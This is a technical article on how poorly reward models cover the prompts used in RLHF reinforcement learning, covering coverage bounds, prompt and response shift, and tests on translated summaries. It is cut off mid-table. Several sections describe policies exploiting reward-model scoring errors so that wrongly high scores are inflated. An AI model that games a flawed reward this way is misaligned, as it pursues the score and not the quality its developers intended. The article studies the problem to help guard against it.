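# How Well Reward Models Cover the Prompts Used in Reinforcement Learning

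## Where prompts enter reward modelling and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements about which of two answers is better. These judgements are used to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for responses that people would probably prefer. The language model being trained, called the policy, then answers a large set of prompts and learns to write responses that score highly. RLHF therefore uses two sets of prompts, which need not match. Annotators compare answers to the labelling prompts, and the policy trains on the RL prompts.

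Suppose most of the labelling prompts are chat requests, such as writing a short story or rewording a paragraph. The developers want the policy to get better at mathematics, so they add competition problems to the RL prompts. The reward model still returns a score for each solution, but the features that separated good stories from bad ones, such as tone, length and tidy layout, are a poor guide to whether the algebra is correct. A fluent wrong solution can score higher than a terse correct one, and RL will train the policy on that score as if it were accurate.

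Both halves of this example have real counterparts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the template for later RLHF work. Contractors sorted the user-submitted prompts used for its reward model by purpose. They labelled 45.6% as open-ended generation, 12.4% as open questions, 11.2% as brainstorming and 8.4% as chat, with no separate category for mathematics. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports similar errors in a reward model that scored sampled answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped substantially, and a non-trivial fraction of correct answers scored below incorrect answers to the same question. These errors alone do not prove that unfamiliar prompts were to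 blame, since mathematics might also be hard for a reward model to judge.

### From preference records to rewards

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual pipeline in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers so that it can follow instructions. They then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they run RL against that reward model.

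A preference record consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. The annotator who compares the responses may be a person or another language model. "Chosen" means only that the annotator preferred y_c to y_r, and both may be wrong.

To turn such records into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another as a function of the difference between their scores:

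P(y_c preferred to y_r | x) = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small added layer that converts its final internal state into one number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average, over all preference records, of

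loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the loss is about 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is about 2.13.

The loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 points to the score of every response to one prompt would leave it unchanged. The absolute level of a score therefore means little. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, reports average scores from one public reward model on several preference datasets. In Arena Human Preference, chosen responses averaged 17.06 and rejected ones 12.08. In HH-RLHF, the averages were −4.23 and −8.41. The levels differ by more than 20 points between the two datasets, but the gaps between chosen and rejected responses are similar, at 4.98 and 4.18. A low score on an unfamiliar kind of prompt is therefore no evidence of a mistake. The damaging mistakes are wrong orderings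 or wrong gaps among responses to the same prompt.

### The RL objective and its KL penalty

In the RL stage the developers draw a prompt, the policy writes one or more responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Written π for the policy and ρ for the distribution of RL prompts, the quantity to maximise is

E_{x∼ρ, y∼π(·|x)} [ r(x, y) ] − β · E_{x∼ρ} [ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ]

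The first term is the average reward. The second penalizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model π_ref, usually the fine-tuned model from which RL started. The coefficient β sets the strength of this penalty. Without a restraint of this kind, the policy can start producing odd text that happens to score well.

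This objective has a known optimum, which shows how a scoring error affects the policy. At the optimum, the probability of each response equals its probability under the reference model, multiplied by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, uses β = 0.05 in its RL experiments. At that value, if the reward model mistakenly scores a wrong answer 0.1 points above a right one, the odds of the wrong answer against the right one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, relative to the reference model. Actual training stops well short of the optimum, so this factor is a limit rather than a forecast. The rescaling also cancels any constant added to all the scores for one prompt, so a wrong overall level does no harm here either.

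Prompts enter this pipeline in exactly two places. The reward model's loss is an average over labelling prompts drawn from ρ_label, and the RL objective is an average over RL prompts drawn from ρ. A kind of prompt that is absent from ρ_label therefore contributes nothing to the reward model's loss, even if it makes up a large share of ρ.

The KL penalty does not close this gap. It compares the policy with the reference model on the given RL prompts, so it restrains only the responses. Even if β were so large that the policy never changed, the reward model would still be scoring answers to unfamiliar prompts. Developers can match the RL prompts to the reward model's training prompts with or without a KL penalty. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe from NVIDIA, took the RL prompts for this stage from the reward model's preference data and dropped the KL penalty.

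### Why the two sets of prompts differ

The main reason is money. A preference label requires someone to read two responses and choose one, and Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A half-million-dollar contract counts as one of the smaller ones, and the data arrives over perhaps six weeks. Labels from a language model cost less than a cent each, but they carry that model's systematic biases into the data. An RL prompt needs no label because the reward model scores the responses. Once the reward model exists, adding ten thousand prompts to the RL set takes more computing time but no annotation.

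InstructGPT is an early example of the asymmetry. Its reward model learned from 33,000 prompts, some submitted by users of OpenAI's API and some written by labellers. Its RL stage used a similar number, 31,000, but all of them came from users and none had human labels.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that most published work either reuses the prompts from reward model training for RL or draws on a generic pool of queries that users are likely to send. With reuse, the reward model scores responses only to prompts it was trained on. The *Nemotron-Cascade* developers chose this approach after finding that prompts outside the reward model's training distribution often made RL unstable. But reuse also limits the policy to practising on the prompts that annotators covered. A wider pool removes that limit, which matters because the RL prompts determine what the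 policy gets better at.

Many teams have no labelling prompts of their own because they download a finished reward model to avoid the expense of preference data. In that case, ρ_label is whatever the model's makers used. The *Rufus-Air* developers, for example, used a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to score the policy's answers to 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. HH-RLHF also contains human preferences, but RL used only its prompts. *RewardBench 2* reports a significant drop in the trained policy's performance with a similar pairing, in which the reward model was trained only on Skywork's data and the RL prompts came from another collection, Tülu 3.

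### Prompt shift and response shift

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a notation that keeps the sources of mismatch apart. The reward model's training inputs follow the distribution ρ_label(x) · π_ref(y|x): draw a labelling prompt, then a response from the model, or mixture of models, that wrote the answers for comparison. During RL the inputs follow ρ(x) · π(y|x). Dividing the second by the first gives

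[ ρ(x) / ρ_label(x) ] × [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Each factor is a density ratio: how many times more common something is in RL than it was in the preference data. The first depends on prompts alone and the second on responses to a given prompt. (Tang and colleagues go on to build coverage coefficients from these ratios, which bound the resulting reward error.)

Prompt shift is a difference between ρ and ρ_label. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on preferences between summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Only the texts to be summarised changed, while the task and the labellers stayed the same.

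Response shift occurs when the policy's current responses differ from those in the preference data for the same prompts. To study it, Lin and colleagues kept the prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and had a newer model, Llama 3 8B, write new responses, once in its instruction-tuned form and once after further preference training. GPT-4 then labelled the new pairs using the original dataset's protocol.

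When prompts change from chat requests to mathematics problems, the responses also become unfamiliar to the reward model, because solutions look nothing like chat replies. This is still prompt shift, though it is easily mistaken for response shift. Response shift is a difference between answers to the same prompt, so there is none if the same model writes all the answers, however unfamiliar the new ones are to the reward model.

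The two shifts also arise at different times. Developers determine the prompt shift when they assemble the RL prompts, and it changes only if they change the mix. Response shift starts small and grows as training changes the policy, though the KL penalty slows this growth. Most published comparisons train a reward model on one dataset and test it on another, which changes prompts and responses together. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) were among the first to measure the two shifts separately, in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*.

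### Covariate shift, and changes in what people prefer

In statistics, covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Suppose arithmetic questions make up 2% of the labelling prompts and 40% of the RL prompts. Their frequency differs, but a correct sum is better than an incorrect one in both settings. The density ratio is 40/2 = 20 for arithmetic and 60/98, or about 0.61, for everything else. Weighting each record in the loss by its ratio would give both groups the share they have in RL. Prompt shift and response shift are both covariate shift as long as one fixed standard of quality applies throughout. Tang and colleagues assume such a standard, a single target reward for every prompt and response.

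People's preferences may also change over time or differ from one person to another, in which case the same prompt with the same two responses gets the opposite label. Ivison and colleagues found a probable example when they trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, directly on different preference datasets. Training on HH-RLHF raised its average safety score from 91.8 to 93.1. Training the original model instead on 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote between anonymous models' answers, lowered the score to 58.1. They suggest that the volunteers generally prefer more toxic responses. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two datasets also contain different prompts and responses.

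Reweighting inputs cannot resolve this kind of disagreement, because weights change how much each record counts but not its label. If the volunteers chose the toxic answer and the developers want the policy to avoid it, a weight of 20 makes that unwanted label count 20 times as much in the reward model's training. Resolving the disagreement requires new labels or a decision about whose labels to use.

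In practice the two problems tend to occur together, because a new collection of prompts usually comes with new annotators. A reward model that does badly on another team's dataset may be failing on unfamiliar questions, or it may be faithfully reproducing its own annotators' taste. It therefore matters that the same labellers judged both the Reddit and the news summaries. Even the same annotators may not judge consistently, however. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) challenges the usual assumption that labels reflect a stable preference plus random noise, and proposes that they may also reflect changes in the annotator's state.

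### The 2018 statement of the problem

This worry predates RLHF for chatbots. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) listed the distribution of feedback among the main obstacles to learning rewards from people. They observed that machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs similar to their training data. But a reward model must also be accurate about situations the agent has never visited, to steer the agent toward good ones and away from bad ones. They judged distributional shift to be more serious for the reward model than for the policy, because fine-tuning can sometimes fix a policy if the reward model still works.

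Their examples came largely from video games, where an agent's own actions carry it into new situations. In the standard language-model setup, as Lambert points out, the starting situations are prompts sampled from a dataset, and the response to one prompt does not affect the next prompt. Prompt shift is therefore a separate problem, and developers can inspect it before training starts. Leike and colleagues thought it unclear what a principled solution would be, so they suggested either detecting unfamiliar inputs and deferring to a human operator, or widening the training data until it covered all the relevant cases.

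## How a prompt mismatch becomes reward error

Developers can use held-out preference labels to measure a reward model's error on prompts like those its annotators saw. The RL prompts have no labels, so developers have to infer the error there. Tang and colleagues prove an upper bound on that error, and the weak points in their derivation help separate dangerous mismatches from harmless ones.

### From training error to error in RL

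We assume that each response y to a prompt x has a true quality r*(x, y) between 0 and 1, and that the reward model's score r(x, y) is on the same scale. The reward model's error is e(x, y) = r(x, y) − r*(x, y). Its training inputs follow the distribution D_train(x, y) = ρ_label(x) · π_ref(y|x), and its inputs during RL follow D_θ(x, y) = ρ(x) · π_θ(y|x), where θ denotes the policy's parameters.

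Let J(θ) be the RL objective computed with the learned reward and J*(θ) the same objective computed with the true reward. Both contain the same KL penalty, so it drops out of the difference:

J(θ) − J*(θ) = E_{D_θ}[ e(x, y) ]

Weighting by the density ratio w(x, y) = D_θ(x, y) / D_train(x, y) turns this average over RL inputs into one over training inputs:

E_{D_θ}[ e ] = E_{D_train}[ w · e ]

Nothing has been lost so far. The approximation comes with the next step, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares:

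| E_{D_train}[ w · e ] | ≤ √E_{D_train}[ w² ] · √E_{D_train}[ e² ]

Tang and colleagues call the first factor the coverage coefficient, C(θ). The density ratio always averages 1 over the training inputs, so its root mean square is 1 if the two distributions are identical and larger otherwise. The second factor is the root mean squared training error. The result is

| J(θ) − J*(θ) | ≤ C(θ) × (root mean squared training error)

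Sampling more RL prompts does not reduce either factor, so the limit on the reward error stays the same. It does shrink the full theorem's separate terms for sampling noise. With one response per prompt, and leaving aside a multiplier for the KL penalty, these terms add up to about 0.03 at 95% confidence for 10,000 prompts and about 0.003 for a million.

Developers cannot normally compute the right-hand side of this inequality because its training error is measured against r*, which they cannot determine from preference labels. The inequality is therefore more useful for reasoning about a mismatch than for quantifying one.

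### Separating prompts from responses

The density ratio is a prompt ratio times a response ratio, so the square of the coverage coefficient is

C(θ)² = E_{x∼ρ_label}[ (ρ(x)/ρ_label(x))² · E_{y∼π_ref}[ (π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))² ] ]

The inner average measures how far the policy has moved on one prompt. Tang and colleagues replace it with its largest value over all labelling prompts, which they write as C_pol(θ)². What remains is the prompt coverage coefficient:

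C_prompt = √E_{x∼ρ_label}[ (ρ(x)/ρ_label(x))² ]

C(θ) ≤ C_prompt × C_pol(θ)

If the policy starts as the model that wrote the responses for comparison, C_pol is 1 at the first step of RL and the whole mismatch is C_prompt. As the policy changes, C_pol grows and can become far larger than any plausible C_prompt. For example, if training makes the policy always give an answer that the reference model gave once in 10,000 tries, C_pol is at least 100. The KL penalty restrains C_pol but not C_prompt.

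### A worked example

Suppose 95% of the labelling prompts are chat and 5% are mathematics, while the RL prompts are half and half. The policy has not moved yet, so only the prompts differ. The reward model's scores are off by 0.1 on every chat response and by 0.3 on every mathematics response, which makes the squared errors 0.01 and 0.09. The density ratios are 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53 for chat and 0.5/0.05 = 10 for mathematics, so

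C_prompt = √(0.95 × 0.53² + 0.05 × 10²) ≈ 2.29

training error = √(0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.09) ≈ 0.118

and the bound is 2.29 × 0.118, or about 0.27. The actual mean absolute error on the RL prompts is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20. (The bound also covers the mean absolute error, since the same steps work with |e| in place of e. The gap between J and J* may be smaller still, because scores that are too high and too low partly cancel.)

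Now cut mathematics to 0.5% of the labelling prompts and leave everything else alone.

| | 5% mathematics | 0.5% mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio, chat | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Density ratio, mathematics | 10 | 100 |
| C_prompt | 2.29 | 7.09 |
| Root mean squared training error | 0.118 | 0.102 |
| Bound on the error in RL | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Actual mean absolute error in RL | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The bound nearly triples even though the reward model is exactly as wrong as before. The training error falls because the hard prompts have become rarer, so a developer who checked this reward model only on held-out labelling prompts would think it had improved.

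The slack comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz step, which is exact only if the error is proportional to the density ratio. In the 5% case, that would take an error of about 0.52 on mathematics and 0.03 on chat. A reward model with these errors is possible and would have the same pooled training error of 0.118, so 0.27 is the best bound that figure alone can give. In the 0.5% case, the matching error on mathematics would be 1.44, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is therefore higher than the true worst case of about 0.54, because it ignores the limits on scores.

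Separate error figures for the two kinds of prompt would make the bound unnecessary, because their weighted average gives 0.20 directly. That is a good reason to measure reward models domain by domain. The example also understates the problem by keeping the error on mathematics at 0.3 however few mathematics labels there are.

Splitting the coverage coefficient into two factors also makes the bound looser. In the 5% case, if the policy moves only on chat prompts, far enough that the root mean square of the response ratio there is 3, then C_pol is 3 and the product is 6.88, but C(θ) is only 2.71. The product is larger because C_pol is the largest value over all prompts, so it doesn't reflect that the policy moved on familiar prompts, where the density ratio is small.

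### No overlap, and texts that never repeat

If the labelling prompts contain no mathematics, the density ratio for mathematics is infinite, and so is the bound. Tang and colleagues rule this case out by assumption. The error itself is still finite, but the preference data are compatible with any scores on mathematics, so they give no guarantee there.

Because the scale is limited, uncovered prompts can add at most their own share of the RL prompts to the mean error. If they make up 2% of RL prompts, they add at most 0.02. Treating thinly covered prompts as uncovered can also tighten the bound. In the 0.5% case, treating mathematics as entirely uncovered gives a bound of 0.55, compared with 0.72 when the few mathematics labels are counted.

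A harder problem is that almost every prompt is new, so two finite collections of prompts have few texts in common even when they come from the same users. The example avoided this by sorting prompts into two bins, but the bins were arbitrary, since mathematics could just as well be split into algebra and geometry. Any useful definition of coverage has to count different texts as similar, and for a reward model the natural way to do this is to compare texts by its internal representations of them.

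*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) works this out for a linear reward, r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y). φ is a fixed list of d numbers describing the prompt and response, such as a language model's final internal state, and η is the list of weights to learn. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, d is 4,096, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), and for the largest GPT-3 it is 12,288. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) between two responses to the same prompt, so fitting the reward model is logistic regression on these differences.

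Covariance matrices then do the job of the density ratio. Let Σ_label be the average of z zᵀ over the labelled pairs and Σ_RL the same average over pairs of responses to RL prompts. If the learned weights are wrong by Δ, the mean squared error in the score gaps is Δᵀ Σ_label Δ on the labelled pairs and Δᵀ Σ_RL Δ in RL. The second can exceed the first by at most a factor of

λ_max( Σ_label^(−1/2) · Σ_RL · Σ_label^(−1/2) )

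where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. This number is large if responses to RL prompts differ in some direction in which the labelled responses hardly ever differed.

In a simple example with two features, layout and correctness, chat pairs differ by one unit in layout only, and mathematics pairs differ by one unit in correctness only. With 5% mathematics in the labels and 50% in RL, the factor is 0.5/0.05 = 10. If half of the chat pairs also contain a factual mistake in one of the two responses, the model learns about correctness from chat labels too, and the factor drops to 0.75/0.525, or about 1.4. C_prompt is still 2.29 because the prompts have not changed.

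So a large prompt mismatch may not matter if familiar prompts activate the same features. That reading is optimistic because it assumes that one internal feature represents both a wrong date and a wrong integral, and that it deserves the same weight in both cases. Zhu and colleagues take φ as given, but actual training usually changes the representation too.

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026), Li, Yi and colleagues acknowledge that training data often fail to fully cover a feature space with thousands of dimensions. They study a related case, RL on too few prompts, and split each feature vector into a part that the training data span and a remainder. Their error bound still shrinks roughly as 1/√n with the number of samples n, but its constant grows with the size of the remainder and with the imbalance between well-covered and barely covered directions.

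### Errors that cannot affect the policy

Suppose the reward model scores every mathematics response exactly 0.3 too low and every chat response exactly 0.1 too high. These errors are the same size as in the worked example, so the bound is still 0.27. Yet the reward model ranks every pair of responses to the same prompt correctly and gets the difference between their scores right.

More generally, any offset b(x) that depends on the prompt alone drops out of both the Bradley-Terry loss and the KL-regularised optimum. In the optimum, the factor e^(b(x)/β) cancels:

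π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) e^(b(x)/β) / Σ_y′ π_ref(y′|x) e^(r(x, y′)/β) e^(b(x)/β) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Σ_y′ π_ref(y′|x) e^(r(x, y′)/β)

Tang and colleagues, however, bound the gap between two values of the objective, and an offset changes that gap. The offset matters when average reward is used to measure quality, but counting it is a mistake when predicting what the policy will learn.

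A better target is the policy's measured improvement over the reference model. Let ẽ(x, y) be the error after subtracting its average over the reference model's responses to the same prompt, which removes any offset. Because ẽ averages zero under the reference model, the response ratio in the derivation can be replaced by the ratio minus 1, and the same steps give

| error in the measured improvement | ≤ C_prompt × √(C_pol(θ)² − 1) × √E_{D_train}[ ẽ² ]

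If the policy has not changed, the right-hand side is zero. Prompt shift does damage only when the policy has also changed, and then it multiplies the effect of that change.

A similar problem arises in feature space. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The labelled difference is (0, 1), so the data contain no information about the first coordinate, and a coverage measure based on the raw features can become arbitrarily large. Subtracting the reference vector (1, 0) from the features first keeps the measure at or below 1. But a single reference vector removes only an offset shared by all prompts, so handling an offset that varies between prompts requires comparing responses within each prompt.

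This cancellation does not always hold in practical RL algorithms. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) examines proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the default algorithm for RLHF. PPO weights its update for a response by the advantage, which is the response's score minus a baseline. The baseline is a second network's prediction of the average score for the prompt. If a prompt's scores shift by b(x), the baseline has to shift by b(x) too. Until it does, PPO makes different updates for two reward models that encode the same preferences. On an unfamiliar kind of prompt, the baseline starts out wrong by whatever arbitrary shift the reward model adds there.

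In plain policy-gradient training, such an error adds noise but no bias. It makes every sampled response to the prompt look good, or every one look bad, and over many samples these effects cancel because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. But PPO also limits the size of its updates, and the limit depends on the sign of the advantage. When a wrong baseline flips that sign, the effects no longer cancel exactly.

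Batch-wide normalisation causes a different problem. Suppose a batch contains two answers to a mathematics prompt, with scores of 2 and 4, and two answers to a chat prompt, with scores of 12 and 14. Subtracting the batch average of 8 leaves −6, −4, +4 and +6, so the update makes the better mathematics answer less likely and the worse chat answer more likely. This effect is noise, but many implementations also divide by the batch's standard deviation, which is 5.1 here. That shrinks the gap between two answers to the same prompt from 2 to 0.39. If both prompts had scores of 2 and 4, the standard deviation would be 1 and the gap would stay at 2. If the developers apply the KL penalty separately, dividing all rewards by 5.1 has the same effect as multiplying β by 5.1, so the offset between the two prompts changes the optimum.

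The remedy is to compare each response only with other responses to the same prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average score gives −1 and +1 for both pairs in this batch. Wu and colleagues sample two responses per prompt and use only the difference in their scores, which removes b(x) exactly. On the HH-RLHF dialogue data, GPT-4 chose their policy's answers over those of a PPO-trained policy 57.0% of the time. Their algorithm differs from PPO in other ways, such as updating on whole responses rather than token by token, so only part of this advantage may come from removing the offset.

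### Lasting bias or slower learning

The remaining errors are in the ordering and spacing of responses to the same prompt. Whether more labels from the same distribution would fix them depends largely on whether the reward model can represent the true reward. If some setting of its parameters gives the right answer for both chat and mathematics, the model can be accurate on both, and chat labels can only help. Otherwise, training has to trade accuracy on one for accuracy on the other, and it favours whichever is more common in the labels.

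The favourable case is the subject of Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They show that ordinary training without any reweighting is then optimal, up to a constant factor, among all methods that use only the labelled data. The excess loss on the target inputs is of order

Tr( I_target · I_source⁻¹ ) / n

where n is the number of labels. I_source measures how precisely the labelled data pin down each parameter, I_target measures how much predictions on the target depend on it, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The shift raises the numerator, but the loss still goes to zero as labels accumulate. In the two-feature example where chat pairs never differ in correctness, the trace is 10.5, against 2 with no shift (assuming annotators are about equally uncertain about every pair). The developers would need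 about five times as many labels for the same accuracy.

The result does not require the inputs to overlap. In one example, a logistic regression, the source inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions and the target inputs lie on the same sphere shifted by a distance r. The two spheres have almost no points in common, so a bound based on density ratios is infinite. The actual loss is of order (d + r²)/n. When d is 4,096, moving the sphere 64 units only doubles the loss. A model of the right form can extrapolate, provided the labelled data vary in every direction that matters.

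Relying heavily on this result would be a mistake. The proof for the logistic example needs a sample size of order d⁴(1 + r⁶), which for 4,096 features is far larger than any realistic preference dataset. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold may not be tight. They also argue that modern networks are expressive enough to be approximately of the right form, but the problem arises because the form is only approximately right.

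Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, study a model class whose best member is within ε of the truth on every input. They use numerical labels and squared error rather than preferences, but the logic carries over. Ordinary training then has a squared error on the target of at most the order of

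C∞ ε² + C∞ log(|F|/δ) / n

where C∞ is the largest density ratio, |F| is the number of candidate functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The second term falls with the number of labels. The first does not, and they prove that it can be real: in the worst case, training on infinite data still ends up with a squared error of almost exactly C∞ ε².

Suppose training can choose between two reward functions. One is off by 0.1 everywhere, and the other is perfect on chat but off by 0.44 on mathematics. If 5% of the labeled prompts are mathematics and the rest are chat, their mean squared training errors are 0.0100 and 0.0097, so training selects the second function, and more labels from the same mix won't change that. On RL prompts that are half mathematics, the selected function has a mean squared error of 0.097, nearly ten times the other function's.

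A model class with approximately the right form may therefore not be good enough when the density ratios are large. If mathematics makes up 0.5% of the labels and half of the RL prompts, C∞ is 100. Then, even if the model class contains a reward function within 0.05 of the truth everywhere, the fitted function can be off by 0.7 on every mathematics answer. This is a worst case, and nothing suggests that typical reward models come close to it.

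Changing which errors the training average counts, or how heavily it counts them, can remove the trade-off. Ge and colleagues prove that in some cases ordinary training settles on the wrong answer, while training weighted by the density ratio finds the best available one. However, the ratio first has to be estimated, and weighting reduces the effective sample size. Amortila and colleagues propose a method that needs no knowledge of the target. It compares candidate functions only on inputs where their predictions differ noticeably, so many tiny improvements on common inputs cannot outweigh a large error on rare ones. This removes the amplification by C∞. Their proof covers finite sets of candidate functions, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a large neural network.

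Real reward models probably suffer from both problems, and the theory suggests a way to tell them apart. If the error on a small labelled sample of RL prompts keeps falling as developers label more prompts of the original kind, the main problem is too little data. If that error levels off while the error on the labelling prompts keeps falling, labelling more prompts of the original kind will not help.

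### How optimisation enlarges the errors

The errors discussed so far are averages over responses chosen without RL. RL favours responses with high scores, including those whose scores are too high by mistake.

Suppose all the responses to a prompt are equally good, and that the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The reward model is then right on average. The optimum of the KL-regularised objective multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β), which moves the average error from zero to s²/β. With β = 0.5, errors of typical size 0.1 on chat inflate the reward by 0.02, and errors of typical size 0.3 on mathematics inflate it by 0.18. Three times the error gives nine times the inflation. (The sharper inequality does well on this case. With no prompt shift, it limits the inflation on mathematics to 0.20.)

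Zhu and colleagues give an extreme example with a linear reward and four possible responses. A policy that always picks the response with the highest learned score falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the annotators make. A pessimistic policy first lowers each response's score according to how poorly the data cover that response, and its shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. This guarantee requires the data to cover the best policy's responses, but not every response that a faulty score might make attractive, which would be hard to list in advance.

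Both examples take the errors as given. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, also ask how a small neural network comes to make them. In their single-index model, a vector x of independent normal variables represents a prompt and response together, and the true reward depends only on x's position along one hidden direction. The network must first find that direction, then fit the shape of the reward along it. The fitted reward, divided by a temperature β and exponentiated, defines the policy. Higuchi and colleagues judge the network by the true reward this policy earns, not by the network's average prediction error.

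Lowering the temperature β concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring responses. This brings it closer to a demanding target policy, with a gain roughly proportional to the change in β, but the harm from reward errors grows faster. If the true reward has a rounded peak, the part of the upper bound that comes from limited data grows as β^(−1.375) and falls only as the fourth root of the number of samples. Keeping this part constant while halving β would therefore take about 45 times as many samples, before counting any loss of coverage. Because these are upper limits, the actual harm may be smaller.

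If the fit concentrates on inputs that an earlier, imperfect reward model scored highly, the bound worsens by an extra factor. This factor can grow steeply as the temperature falls, because the training weight gathers in a narrow region where the high scores may be wrong. Too low a temperature also makes the network learn from a few misleading high-reward samples before it has found the hidden direction.

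The single-index model combines prompt and response in x, so it has no separate distribution of prompts to shift. In RLHF, the exponential weighting acts within each prompt. The policy cannot shift toward prompts on which the reward model is more accurate, so it exploits errors on the prompts the developers supply. The standard objective also applies the same β to every prompt, so a value that suits chat can be much too low for mathematics. In the example with normally distributed errors, limiting inflation on mathematics to 0.02 would require raising β from 0.5 to 4.5, which would leave the policy very little room to improve on chat.

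## How much accuracy reward models lose on unfamiliar prompts

Researchers need preference labels on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts to measure the loss directly. The reward model scores both responses in each labelled pair, and its reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. These tests involve no RL, so they measure the reward model alone.

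### Summaries in translation

LeVine and colleagues used translation to test unfamiliar prompts separately from unfamiliar responses. They tested a public DeBERTa reward model from the OpenAssistant project on pairs of English summaries like those it had trained on. They machine-translated the prompts (the texts to be summarised), the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time. They kept the original labels, assuming that translation doesn't change which summary is better, so every version had labels from the same annotators.

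| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered the reward model's accuracy by 2.0 percentage points, and translating the responses lowered it by 6.6. Accuracy was originally 22.3 points above the 50% expected from guessing, so translating the prompts removed about 9% of that margin and translating the responses removed about 30%.

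The last column compares the model's confidence with its accuracy. Confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred, so it depends only on the gap between the two scores. If a model is 80% confident on a group of pairs, it should be right on 80% of them. The calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands.

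Translating the prompts reduced this calibration error. If the model was overconfident in every confidence band, its average confidence must have fallen from about 87% to 81%, nearly three times as much as its accuracy. So the translated prompts affected the scores mostly by bringing them closer together. Translating the responses increased the error, because the model was wrong more often but remained confident.

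To vary the strength of the shift, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words with increasing probability. Accuracy fell as garbling increased, and again damaged responses did more harm than damaged prompts. With lightly garbled responses, accuracy dropped faster than confidence. With heavily garbled ones, confidence dropped enough that calibration became better than on clean text. Good calibration does not make a model useful, since one that is right half the time and 50% confident is perfectly calibrated. Low confidence is therefore a poor warning of mild response shift, and the same paper tests a separate detector. The translation results resembled those at a garbling rate of about 15%, a mild shift by this measure.

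When prompts were made entirely of random words, accuracy fell less than LeVine and colleagues expected. They suggested that reward models are relatively insensitive to unfamiliar prompts.

### Robust to the prompt, or indifferent to it

This insensitivity has two possible explanations. The reward model may extract enough meaning from foreign prompts to apply the same standard to them, which LeVine and colleagues conjecture is an effect of pretraining on many languages. Or it may hardly use the prompt at all. One summary is often visibly more fluent or complete, and a model can detect that without the source article. The random-word result favours the second explanation, since those prompts had no meaning to extract.

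A similar test on mathematics gives a more mixed answer. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, used reward models trained on correct and incorrect solutions rather than on preferences. They measured best-of-N accuracy: a language model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model picks the one with the highest score, and the pick counts if it is correct. They then deleted the problem from the reward model's input, or swapped in a different problem. These are the average results over four sets of problems for a small Llama model with N = 8:

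| Input to the reward model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No reward model, one answer per problem | 24.8% |
| Right problem and solution | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 32.2% |
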